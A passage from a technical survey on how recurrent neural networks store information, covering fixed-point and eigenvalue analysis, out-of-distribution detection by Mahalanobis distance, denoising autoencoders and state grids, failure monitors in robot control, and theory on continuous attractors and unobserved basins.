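where ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors belonging to λ. The product ℓ · Bx measures how far the word moves the stored total, and r is the direction in which the total is stored. In the trained networks, ℓ · Bx was large and of opposite sign for positive and negative words, and r pointed along the curve of fixed points. The networks were, to a good approximation, counting positive and negative words.

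The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| converts the eigenvalue into a memory length, the number of steps in which a signal falls to 37 per cent of its initial size. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, it was about 1,000 words for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. The average review had about 175 words. With a time constant of 1,000 words, 84 per cent of the first word's effect remains after an average review, but only 5 per cent remains after a text of 3,000 words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test the network on texts that long. The fading would not necessarily cause errors, because a long review that is consistently favourable can still get the right label from its last few hundred words. Failures would probably occur mainly where the decisive evidence comes early.

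The linear approximation was much less reliable over many steps than over one. Its single-step error was around 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse, so the problem was the approximation rather than linear models in general. The counting account is also incomplete because it ignores word order. In a follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) started their searches from 10,000 visited states and found that words such as "not" move the state into additional dimensions that change the effect of the words that follow. A forecast based on the line alone would therefore miss failures involving negation.

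With more than two classes, the shape of the fixed points depends on how the classes are related. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, found that three separate topics give a triangle of slow points and four give a tetrahedron. In general, N separate classes need N − 1 dimensions, because the network only has to track how the classes compare. In artificial data with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. Star ratings gave a plane with either three or five classes, since one dimension corresponded roughly to sentiment and the other to its intensity. When a text could have several labels, N labels needed N dimensions, and two labels gave a square.

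Aitken and colleagues could predict these dimensions from word counts in the training data, although strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced them. They predicted the network's internal geometry, not its mistakes, but the geometry suggests one kind of mistake. A network that tracks only comparisons discards the total amount of evidence. In the idealised triangle, a text about none of the three topics and a text with equal evidence for all three both leave the state near the centre, so a detector that uses only the final state could not tell them apart.

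The same mechanism appears in four types of network, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of any one type. A later universality study compares fixed points across many more.

### What the search can miss

All these searches began at or near states that the networks visit in ordinary use. This is sensible for explaining ordinary behaviour, but OOD inputs may take the network to other states. Suppose the tanh network's training states all lie between 0.5 and 1. Gradual descent on q from any of them ends at 0.957, so the researcher would conclude that the network has one attractor and would miss the boundary at 0 and the negative basin.

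*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used an even narrower search, with six starting points for each rhythm. These were the network's average activity and five copies of it with very slight random changes. That may be enough to find the fixed point associated with the rhythm, but it reveals little about the rest of the space. Software options can narrow the results further. The package rnntoolkit can discard fixed points far from the starting states, and renn can discard isolated points, though it doesn't by default. Anyone looking for the causes of OOD failure should leave both options off.

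Some networks can be searched exhaustively for fixed points. ReLU units divide the state space into regions within which the update is linear, so one can solve for a fixed point in each region and check whether the solution lies there. However, a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ regions. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, proved that far fewer regions need to be searched if the matrix of recurrent weights has low rank, because the dynamics are then confined to a few dimensions. With 128 units and rank 2, at most 8,257 regions remain out of about 3 × 10³⁸. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) describes a search that moves from region to region until it reaches a true fixed point or gets stuck in a loop. The guarantee from Pals and colleagues does not cover the networks used for text, whose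 units are smooth. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* that for high-dimensional systems in general, even the location of the fixed points is unknown.

Eigenvalues can also mislead about short-term behaviour. The Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, which suggests that a displacement halves at every step. But a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), and its length does not fall below 1 until the eighth step. In the meantime, the state may leave the region where the linear approximation holds, or cross into another basin.

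This kind of temporary growth occurs in trained networks. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes a single image over 50 internal steps. At the fixed points he found, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, yet a small perturbation in the most sensitive direction grew by a median factor of 3.2 in one step, and in one case by a factor of 74. This growth factor is the largest singular value of J, so it is worth reporting alongside the eigenvalues.

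### Searching from unfamiliar states

To find where an OOD input leads the network, one can repeat the search with that input. For networks that compute a function of a constant input, *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) runs a full trial with the input of interest, takes the final hidden state as the starting point, and minimises q with the input held at the same value. The study used this method to find the fixed point for each input value, and it works equally well for values outside the trained range. For an unusually long sequence, the natural starting points are the states reached beyond the training length, with x set to zero or to a neutral element such as an uninformative word.

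It is best to run a second set of searches from the training states with the same x, so that any difference in the results comes from the starting points. Finding which basin each OOD state is in then requires running the network itself from that state, with x still held constant. Some runs may return to an attractor that ordinary inputs also reach, and the readout there gives the network's final answer. Others may end at an attractor that no training state reaches, or may drift or cycle without settling. If the input keeps changing, as it does in text, the result describes only what would happen if x stayed fixed from that point.

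Hannagan's restarts are a good example of how widely to vary the starting states. The Continuous Thought Machine also carries a memory that changes at every step, so he froze that memory along with the image and ran the update repeatedly. All 3,456 restarts, from random states and from states belonging to other images, converged to the same fixed point as the original run. This is good evidence against a second basin in the regions he sampled. Since all the images came from a standard test set, the result does not show where the fixed point would be for an unfamiliar image. The fixed point also moved at every step as the memory changed, and the state was on average seven times closer to the previous fixed point than to the current one, so even in this case the network never settled.

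Searching for fixed points with the OOD input can reveal a failure that the fixed points for ordinary inputs would not suggest. Suppose the tanh network receives a constant input x, so that its update is h → tanh(2h + x), and suppose it stores a negative value and x never exceeded 0.5 in training. At x = 0.5 the network still has a stable negative fixed point, at about −0.80, so the memory survives however long the input lasts. At about x = 0.533 this point merges with the unstable one and both disappear. If x is 0.6, a state that starts at −0.957 becomes positive at the twelfth step. If the input stops after eleven steps, the state is at −0.15, which is still in the negative basin for x = 0, so the memory recovers.

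The researcher can work all this out from the weights and the value 0.6, without seeing the network fail. Whether the change of sign is an error depends on the task, since a network that is supposed to follow strong, lasting inputs should change its answer.

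## Measuring distance from the training states

To raise an alarm while a network is running, a monitor has to score how much each hidden state differs from the training states. Mahalanobis distance is the usual starting point because it requires only the mean and covariance of the training states. Denoising autoencoders and grids of cells can capture distributions of training states with more complicated shapes. All of these methods measure unfamiliarity, so a separate test has to establish whether a high score is associated with a wrong output.

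### Mahalanobis distance

If m is the mean of the training states and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a state h is

D²(h) = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m).

Suppose a network has two hidden units that usually rise and fall together. Over the training states, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The states (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.12 from the mean. But the training states have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the units are equal and only 0.1 along the one where they are opposite, so the Mahalanobis distances are √(4.5/1.9) = 1.5 and √(4.5/0.1) = 6.7. The second distance is larger because that combination of values is very unusual, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

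D² sums the squared displacement along each principal component, divided by that component's variance. With many dimensions, a large displacement along one component can be hard to detect in the sum. If the training states of a 1,000-unit network followed a normal distribution, D² would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. Moving a state by five standard deviations along one component adds only 25, which is well within ordinary variation.

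The covariance matrix also has no inverse unless the sample of states is large enough to vary in every direction. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does. This reduces the weight of the narrowest directions. In the earlier example, the state was ten standard deviations out in a direction with a variance of 0.01. Adding 0.1 to that variance would cut the state's distance from 10 to about 3.

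### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. It does not depend on a particular threshold, so it does not show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

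A detector can also have a high AUROC for unfamiliarity but predict errors poorly. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 familiar inputs wrong and 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A detector scores every unfamiliar input above every familiar one, but ranks the inputs within each group at random. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, 0.72 for separating wrong outputs from right ones, and 0.5 for separating them among the unfamiliar inputs alone. If the network made errors at the same rate in both groups, the 0.72 would fall to 0.5.

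Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that best catches errors. A study of failure prediction therefore has to compute AUROC for separating wrong outputs from right ones.

### Subtracting what all classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones along the 120 components with the largest variance in a trained image classifier. The two groups looked alike along the remaining components, which contributed so much to the total Mahalanobis distance that they obscured the difference.

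Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. For each class k, they compute Dₖ², the squared distance from the class mean, using a covariance shared by all classes. They then subtract D₀², the squared distance from the mean of all the training data, using the covariance of all the data. The score is the smallest of these differences.

Suppose two classes of equal size have means at −3 and 3 along a first axis, with variance 1 around each mean, and both have mean 0 and variance 1 along a second axis. All the data together then have a variance of 10 along the first axis. A state at (0, 0), midway between the classes, has a squared distance of 9 from either class and 0 from the whole, so its relative score is 9 − 0 = 9. A state at (3, 4) has a squared distance of 16 from the nearer class and 16.9 from the whole, so its relative score is 16 − 16.9 = −0.9, the same as at the class mean (3,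 0). The state at (3, 4) is therefore the more unusual of the two by ordinary distance, but as typical as a class mean by relative distance.

The subtraction could be a drawback in recurrent networks. If the second axis were a slow drift that affects every class as inputs get longer, the relative score would cancel that drift, which a researcher studying long inputs wants to see.

Ren and colleagues tested the relative version on non-recurrent networks. For classifiers they trained from scratch, it raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on one pair of image collections and from 0.53 to 0.69 on DNA sequences. Output confidence alone reached 0.80 and 0.67, so the relative version was only slightly better than this simple baseline. When large pre-trained models were fine-tuned, the ordinary distance usually did about as well as the relative one, except on DNA. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps,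 the test accuracy of the DNA classifier trained from scratch rose from 82.2 to 85.7 per cent, but the ordinary distance became a worse detector, with its AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.53.

### One distribution, or one for each step

Unlike an image classifier, which produces one feature vector per image, a recurrent network produces a state at every step. The researcher therefore has to decide which training states to compare each new state with.

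The simplest choice is to pool the states from all steps. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robot controllers, fitting one normal distribution to the states from successful runs and another to those from failed runs. A state's score is the difference between its distances to the two distributions, so the method needs examples of failure. Without such examples, one can fit a single distribution to ordinary runs.

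Pooling states across time steps discards their timing. Suppose a unit counts inputs, and on 20-step training sequences its value at step t has a mean of t and a standard deviation of 1. The pooled values have a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.9. If the unit has a value of 5 at step 18, its count is 13 too low, but it is less than one standard deviation from the pooled mean. Under a separate distribution for step 18, it is 13 standard deviations from the mean.

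Fitting a separate distribution for each time step requires many more training sequences, because each sequence contributes only one state to each covariance matrix. There is also no distribution for steps beyond the longest training sequence, which here has 20 steps. If the researcher uses the step-20 distribution for later steps, a counter that correctly reaches 30 at step 30 is ten standard deviations from the mean. With the pooled distribution, it is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so either choice would probably flag a correct state.

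A third option is to treat the whole trajectory as one long vector. This can reveal a hidden state that stays too long in an ordinary region, but the covariance matrix becomes very hard to estimate, because 100 units over 50 steps give a vector of 5,000 numbers. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026) applies the method to windows of rocket-engine signals instead of hidden states. The threshold distance for an anomaly was often 30 or 40 per cent above the value that a normal distribution implies. A high score showed that a window contained an anomaly but not where it was, and shorter windows located it better.

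One can also score each step separately and combine the scores. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds up the Mahalanobis distances over a run and raises a warning when the total passes a threshold set using successful runs. Since distances are never negative, a fixed threshold will trigger a warning on any run that lasts long enough. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that varies with time.

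Successive states of one trajectory are not independent observations, so Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate the threshold on whole trajectories. With 99 calibration trajectories, for example, one could find the score that 5 per cent of the steps in each trajectory exceed, sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than 5 per cent of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar inputs but gives no guarantee of detecting unfamiliar ones.

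Time can also distort the evaluation. Mittag and colleagues compare the scores of disturbed runs only with those of undisturbed runs at the same time steps, so scores that merely rise with time don't improve a detector's results. In a simulated lunar landing, several of their eight detectors picked up disturbed observations and sudden changes of regime very well. Delayed observations were still difficult to detect, probably because a delayed observation can look normal on its own. The detectors used the observed state of the lander, not the hidden state of a network.

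### The best layer depends on the shift

In a network with several layers, distance can also be measured at each layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays without medical devices and tested them on X-rays with pacemakers. In one classifier, the distance at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure it, had an AUROC of 0.571, compared with 0.751 at the best layer. When the network was trained only on X-rays of men and tested on X-rays of women, the best layer was earlier in the network and reached 0.722, compared with 0.556 at the last hidden layer. The best layer also varied with the type of artificial mark pasted into the images.

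Anthony and Kamnitsas used the unfamiliar images to find the best layers, so these figures are an upper limit for a monitor set up beforehand. They suggest running several detectors at different depths. They tested only feedforward image models, but recurrent networks often have several layers, each with its own hidden state, so the choice of layer arises there too.

### Correcting a noisy state

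A covariance matrix describes training states as a single ellipsoid. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, use a more flexible description, which they call **state reification**. They model the distribution of the hidden states and move unfamiliar states towards it. One of their two mechanisms is a denoising autoencoder, a second network r that learns to remove noise from hidden states:

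1. Record hidden states h on the training data.
2. Add random Gaussian noise a, with variance σ², to each of them.
3. Train r to return the original state, by minimising ||r(h + a) − h||².
4. For a new state h, take the reconstruction error ||r(h) − h||² as the score.

For small noise, the correction r(h) − h is approximately σ² times the gradient of the log probability density of the training states, so it points towards more probable states. If the training states follow a normal distribution, the ideal correction for a displacement l along a component with variance λ has length lσ²/(λ + σ²). With σ² = 0.25, a displacement of 1 along a component with variance 0.01 gives a correction of 0.96, whereas a displacement of 4 along a component with variance 4 gives only 0.24. As with Mahalanobis distance, the same displacement counts for more along a component with lower variance.

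The autoencoder can also detect the hole in a ring of states, which Mahalanobis distance misses. For a ring of radius 1 and smaller noise (σ² = 0.0625), the ideal denoiser moves a state 0.1 from the centre out to 0.62, a correction of 0.52, but moves a state on the ring by only about 0.03. With σ² = 0.25, the corrections would be about 0.10 for the state in the hole and 0.14 for the state on the ring, so the state in the hole would look more ordinary. At the exact centre the correction is zero, because every direction is equally likely. A trained denoiser only approximates the ideal one, and Lamb and colleagues warn that the direction of the correction is not guaranteed far from the training states, because training rarely samples such points. Mittag and colleagues note that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error.

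Lamb and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on an LSTM with 1,000 units that predicted the next character of Wikipedia text. During training they always gave the network the real preceding characters, but at test time they fed it its own sampled characters, which could drift away from real text. The average reconstruction error was 103 per cent of its level on real text after 50 sampled steps, 112 per cent after 180 and 134 per cent after 300.

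The increase is therefore only 3 per cent after 50 steps and about a third after 300. Lamb and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the network moves away from its training states. That seems right on average, but they don't report the spread between sequences or an AUROC. If the error on ordinary sequences had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the AUROC would be about 0.54 after 50 steps and 0.89 after 300. If the standard deviation were 50 per cent, the AUROC after 300 steps would be about 0.68. They also did not measure whether the text got worse as the error rose, so the experiment tests whether the states move away from the training states, but not whether this predicts failure.

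Their other experiments address failure more directly, by correcting states instead of scoring them. They trained networks with 10 hidden units to decide whether a binary sequence of length 10 had an odd number of ones, using 256 of the 1,024 possible sequences. Networks with reification did better on the remaining sequences than both plain networks and networks with the same extra layers but no denoising objective. This suggests that keeping states near familiar ones helps. However, the correction was also applied during training, so the gain may come more from different learned weights than from repairing states at test time.

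### DeepStellar: comparing traces through a grid

Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, divide the state space into cells and record which cells a trajectory visits. They build the grid from the training data:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and reduce its hidden states to k principal components.
2. Divide the range of each component into m equal intervals, which gives mᵏ cells.
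3. Count how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell, and turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next cell depends only on the present one.

The similarity of two inputs is the number of cells that both trajectories visit divided by the number that at least one visits. A second score applies the same ratio to transitions between cells. Two recordings, "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", scored 0.71 on cells and 0.64 on transitions. Neither score uses the probabilities of the Markov chain or how often a trajectory returns to a cell.

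Du and colleagues tested two versions of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech, and two classifiers of handwritten digits, one an LSTM and the other a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network). DeepSpeech had up to 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, and the digit classifiers had 128. The researchers attacked one version of DeepSpeech and both digit classifiers with adversarial inputs, which contain tiny changes designed to make a network give a wrong answer. The attacks on DeepSpeech aimed to make it transcribe the audio as one of 11 commands. The attacks on the digit classifiers used three standard methods, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool.

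The detector compares the trace of a suspect input with the traces of reference inputs that get the same answer from the network. For a digit classified as a 3, the references are training images of 3s. For speech, a text-to-speech program creates the references from the network's transcript. An adversarial input's trace should differ from those of its references, because the input resembles them only in the answer it gets. A simple classifier learns a cut-off from examples of ordinary and adversarial inputs.

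Across 13 grids and two similarity measures, the best AUROC for speech was 0.89. For the digit LSTM, it was 0.97 against FGSM and 0.93 against each of the other two attacks. Du and colleagues call these figures accuracy. The results depended heavily on the grid. The grid with three components and 80 intervals per component gave the 0.97, but it gave exactly 0.5 for speech. A plausible reason is that a grid can be so fine that even similar trajectories share almost no cells. The finest grid for speech had 15.8 million occupied cells.

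Adversarial inputs are a convenient kind of OOD input for this method because the attacker chooses them to change the network's answer. A detector that separates them from ordinary inputs therefore also separates errors from correct answers. Other OOD inputs, such as longer sequences or new combinations, do not necessarily cause errors. A longer sequence is also likely to visit more cells, which lowers its similarity to shorter references even when the network answers correctly.

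Another of their experiments is more relevant to natural shifts. They took 100 recordings that the speech networks transcribed correctly and made 10,000 variants by changing speed and volume, filtering frequencies and adding noise. The less a variant's trace resembled the original's, the more its transcript tended to differ, with rank correlations as strong as −0.54 for one network and −0.62 for the other. This links hidden states to errors in large recurrent networks. But the method needs the clean original, which a monitor in use would not have, and they did not compare it with the network's confidence.

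### Detectors against task failure

Few tests compare a distance in a recurrent network's hidden states with both task failure and output confidence. The closest recent work is in robot control, most directly that of Seo and colleagues. Their robot uses a world model, which is built around a recurrent network and predicts how its own internal state will change after each action. They wanted to identify situations in which the robot could no longer avoid failure.

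Their first test used a simulated car. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives, none of which entered the failure region. They trained safety monitors that treated a predicted state as dangerous if one of several scores was too high, and compared the monitors' verdicts with an exact solution. They measured agreement by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts on safe states and the share on dangerous states, so guessing gives 0.5.

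| Score | Safe situations recognised | Unsafe situations recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the internal state | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Improbability of the state and action together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Largest variance predicted by any of several models | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Variance between the models' average predictions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disagreement between the models, with expected noise removed | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

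A score based on the internal state alone missed 44 per cent of the unsafe situations. Seo and colleagues explain that the world model often returns a familiar state when predicting something absent from its training data. In one prediction, the car enters the forbidden region and then jumps back to a safe place. The predicted state then looks normal, though its combination with the action can still look new. The largest predicted variance, the closest measure in the comparison to output confidence, did better than the state alone. But the test was designed so that failure and unfamiliarity coincide, which favours detectors of unfamiliarity.

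In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, and the training data included failures. Without a safety filter, the arm failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 trials. A filter that detected only known kinds of failure reduced this to 30 per cent. Adding a density estimate for unfamiliar situations reduced it to 24 per cent, and adding disagreement between models reduced it to 20 per cent. The variance between models gave the lowest failure rate, 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of trials unfinished, compared with 8 per cent for disagreement. Detecting unfamiliar situations therefore helped to avoid failures even when unfamiliarity and failure no longer coincided, although these rates also depend on how well the filter's replacement actions worked.

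In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) used a recurrent world model's prediction error as the score, instead of a distance between states. When they increased gravity by 50 per cent, a simulated walker kept falling, and the error rose with each fall. When they hit a flying drone with a broomstick, the error also rose sharply, but the drone recovered. They could not distinguish some other changes from noise, and they report no detection rates.

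Larger comparisons exist for robot controllers that are not recurrent. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on a controller that succeeded in 40.3 per cent of runs. The distance detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on seen tasks and 0.61 on unseen ones. *ReAP* (2026) compared a novelty score called LogpZO with STAC, which measures whether a controller's successive action plans agree and so uses only outputs. LogpZO scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.65 against 0.61 for folding cloth, 0.89 against 0.72 for stacking plates and 0.63 against 0.55 for picking up cubes. The differences between tasks are larger than most of those between the two methods.

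Even a clear rise in distance may come too late to predict failure. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance for a robot scooping rice peaked about 25 seconds into a run, when the spoon had moved outside the target bowl and the robot could not recover. Among the better controllers, those with similar distance profiles differed in their success at the task. The study concludes that the distance is more useful for recognising that a robot is failing or stuck than for predicting its final performance.

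## What theory guarantees outside the training states

Fixed-point searches give results about one trained network at a time, but two theoretical papers reach more general conclusions. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows how a measured drift speed bounds the error in a stored value, which supports forecasts from hidden states. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that data from one basin can leave behaviour in another basin entirely undetermined.

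### Why an exact continuum of fixed points is fragile

A network that has to remember a continuous quantity would ideally have a fixed point for every value. A line attractor is one example of such a **continuous attractor**, and a ring of fixed points that attracts nearby states is another. The smallest example that Ságodi and colleagues analyse has two ReLU units in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − x₂)

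dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative entry is a fixed point, so the difference x₁ − x₂ can store any value from −1 to 1.

If each unit suppresses the other with a strength of 0.999 instead of 1, the difference shrinks with a time constant of 1,000, and the only fixed point left is the one where the two units are equal. With a strength of 1.001, the difference grows at the same rate until one unit is silent. This leaves a stable fixed point at each end of the line and an unstable one in the middle. The continuum needs an eigenvalue of exactly 0 (or exactly 1 for a network that updates in steps), and almost any change to the weights moves it. For small random changes to the four recurrent weights, Ságodi and colleagues calculate a probability of 3/4 that a single stable point remains and 1/4 that three fixed points do.

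Training never sets weights exactly, so a trained network will not have a perfect continuum. But in both altered networks, the sum x₁ + x₂ still settles close to 1, with a time constant of about 0.5 time units. States reach almost the same line as before, then move along it about 2,000 times more slowly. The line has become a **slow manifold**, a curve or surface that states approach quickly and then move along slowly.

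A theorem by Fenichel generalizes this. The continuum must be bounded and normally hyperbolic, which for a continuous attractor means that it attracts nearby states at a rate that stays clearly above zero everywhere along it. Any sufficiently small and smooth change to the dynamics then leaves a slow manifold of the same shape, which still attracts states. Its distance from the original is at most proportional to the size of the change. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be, and it needs extra conditions for ReLU networks, whose dynamics have kinks. Sussillo and Barak observed that their averaging network kept its sheet of slow points when they added random noise to the weights, and Ságodi and colleagues use the theorem to explain this.

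The change does affect the motion along the manifold. On a ring, either the state circulates forever or there are equal numbers of stable points and saddles, alternating around the ring. In a six-neuron model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points.

### From drift to error

Suppose a network stores an angle θ on such a ring and, without input, the angle changes by at most e per step. The total change after T steps cannot exceed the sum of the individual changes:

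|θ(T) − θ(0)| ≤ |θ(1) − θ(0)| + … + |θ(T) − θ(T−1)| ≤ eT.

A drift of at most 0.001 radians per step gives an error of at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, after 100 steps. If the task tolerates an error of 0.2 radians, the memory stays within that tolerance for at least 200 steps, even if no training sequence was that long. Ságodi and colleagues state the bound in continuous time and for the average over all stored values, but the same argument applies to each value separately.

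The bound describes the worst case, so a network may stay accurate for much longer than it guarantees. The error in an angle cannot exceed π, so at a drift of 0.001 radians per step the bound becomes uninformative after about 3,142 steps. The bound also leaves out noise. Independent random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per step typically add up to 0.1 radians after 100 steps, which is as much as the bound allows for drift over the same period.

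The bound applies only while the state stays on the manifold. Ságodi and colleagues give four conditions under which a memory network must be close to a continuous attractor:

1. Hidden states correspond smoothly, and almost one to one, to the stored values.
2. The speed at which the stored value drifts has an upper limit.
3. The memory withstands small disturbances of the state.
4. The memory withstands small changes to the dynamics, such as changes to the weights.

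If all four conditions hold, some change to the dynamics no larger than the maximum drift would make the memory perfect. The maximum drift therefore also measures how far the network is from one with perfect memory.

A plot can fail to show a violation of the third condition. Ságodi and colleagues built networks of ten units using a method that places fixed points at chosen positions on a ring. The state returned to the ring when they displaced it by 0.01 within the plane of the ring, but it typically moved away when they displaced it by only 0.00001 in directions that included the other dimensions. Someone who saw only the plane would mistake this for a reliable memory, and the drift along the ring would not reveal the instability either.

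Movement of the hidden state can be harmless. In some of the trained networks, the hidden state never stopped moving, but it circulated in a direction that hardly affected the output. Drift therefore has to be measured in the stored value that the readout gives, as well as in the hidden state.

### Drift and error in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks with three kinds of unit, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, and added noise to the hidden states during training. In one task, the network received an angular velocity at each of 256 steps and had to output the resulting heading. They measured the drift as follows:

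1. Run 1,024 trajectories without noise, and let each continue for 16 times the length of a training trial.
2. Keep the parts where the speed is below a thousandth of the highest speed on that trajectory.
3. Fit a closed curve to the states in these parts.
4. Compute the motion at sample points on the curve without input, convert it into a change of angle using the readout, and take the largest value.

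The analysis covered only networks that had learned the task well. Their average error after 256 steps was within the bound of 256 times the maximum drift per step. The bound follows from arithmetic, so this result mainly confirms that the fitted curve and the sampled speeds describe the memory the networks actually use. The bound also held for networks that tracked two angles at once, whose slow manifold was a torus.

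Over much longer periods, the maximum drift predicts the error poorly. A drifting state eventually settles at a stable fixed point, so the final error depends on the number and spacing of these points. The average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. If the state circulates instead, the error eventually reaches π. Two networks can therefore do equally well for 256 steps and have very different errors later.

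For example, if the stored angle θ changes by 0.001 sin(kθ) at each step, there are k evenly spaced stable points, and the maximum drift is 0.001 per step whatever the value of k.

| | 1 stable point | 16 stable points |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the error after 256 steps | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Average error after 256 steps | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average final error | 1.57 | 0.10 |

With one stable point, every stored angle ends up at the same value, so the average error is 1.57 radians, no better than guessing. With sixteen stable points, each angle moves to the nearest one and stays there.

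Researchers can find both the drift and the fixed points before any long test, and so can use them to forecast errors. The evidence for the long-run forecast is not fully independent, because Ságodi and colleagues calculated the final errors from the same measured flow that they used to find the fixed points. They did check that long runs of the networks ended at the stable points they had found.

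*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses these measurements to compare network designs. In the paper's own design, a second group of units tracks the network's overall activity and divides the input to the first group accordingly. On a task that required holding an angle without input, this design's maximum drift was between about 0.001 and 0.0001. If these figures are in radians per step, an error of 0.1 radians would take at least 100 to 1,000 steps to accumulate. GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn this task, so their drift on it is unknown. On a task with changing input, these networks mostly broke the ring into stable points separated by saddles. If the stable points are numerous and well spread, they limit the final error, although Gu and colleagues regard the broken ring as a defect.

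### What one basin reveals about another

A longer delay is an unfamiliar input, but the state stays on a ring whose flow the researcher has already measured. The drift bound therefore extends a forecast to later times, but not to new regions of the state space. Göring and colleagues study those regions.

Göring and colleagues study dynamical systems reconstruction, in which a network learns from measurements of a system, such as a pendulum or a neuron, and then has to reproduce the system's behaviour on its own. Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin. A network generalises to an **unobserved basin** if it learned only from trajectories in other basins but shows the right long-run behaviour from starting states in this one. They measure the error in two ways. The first compares how much time the real and reconstructed trajectories spend in each part of the state space.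 The second is the share of starting states from which the network fails to reach an attractor of the right type in the right place. If a network misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of its basin.

For flexible models such as recurrent networks, infinitely many solutions can provably fit the observed basin perfectly and still have an error above some fixed level in the unobserved one. This is because a trajectory never leaves its basin, so the dynamics elsewhere don't affect the data.

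For example, the one-unit network with the update h → tanh(2h) has one attractor at 0.957 and another at −0.957. Suppose all the data come from positive states. An update that is tanh(2h) for positive h and ½ tanh(4h) for negative h would produce exactly the same data. The two halves join smoothly, because both have a slope of 2 at zero. But negative states would now converge to about −0.479 instead of −0.957. If the update for negative h were 2h, negative states would grow in magnitude without limit. He and Wu constructed their twin learners in a similar way.

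Knowing the form of the equations can remove the ambiguity. One of the systems that Göring and colleagues use is the Duffing system, which describes a damped mass in a landscape with two hollows. If x is its position and y its velocity,

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³,

and the mass comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. A researcher who knows that the second equation contains only y, x and x³ has three coefficients to find. The same coefficients apply in both hollows, so a trajectory in one can determine the behaviour in the other. A method called SINDy, which selects terms from a list supplied by the researcher, did recover both attractors from data on one side. When the list lacked the cubic term, it failed.

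Even with the right list of terms, some trajectories contain too little information to determine the equations. If all the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations doesn't change the fit, because this expression is zero at every data point. Göring and colleagues prove that, apart from such cases, one trajectory is enough if the list includes the right terms.

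### Missing an attractor, and forgetting one

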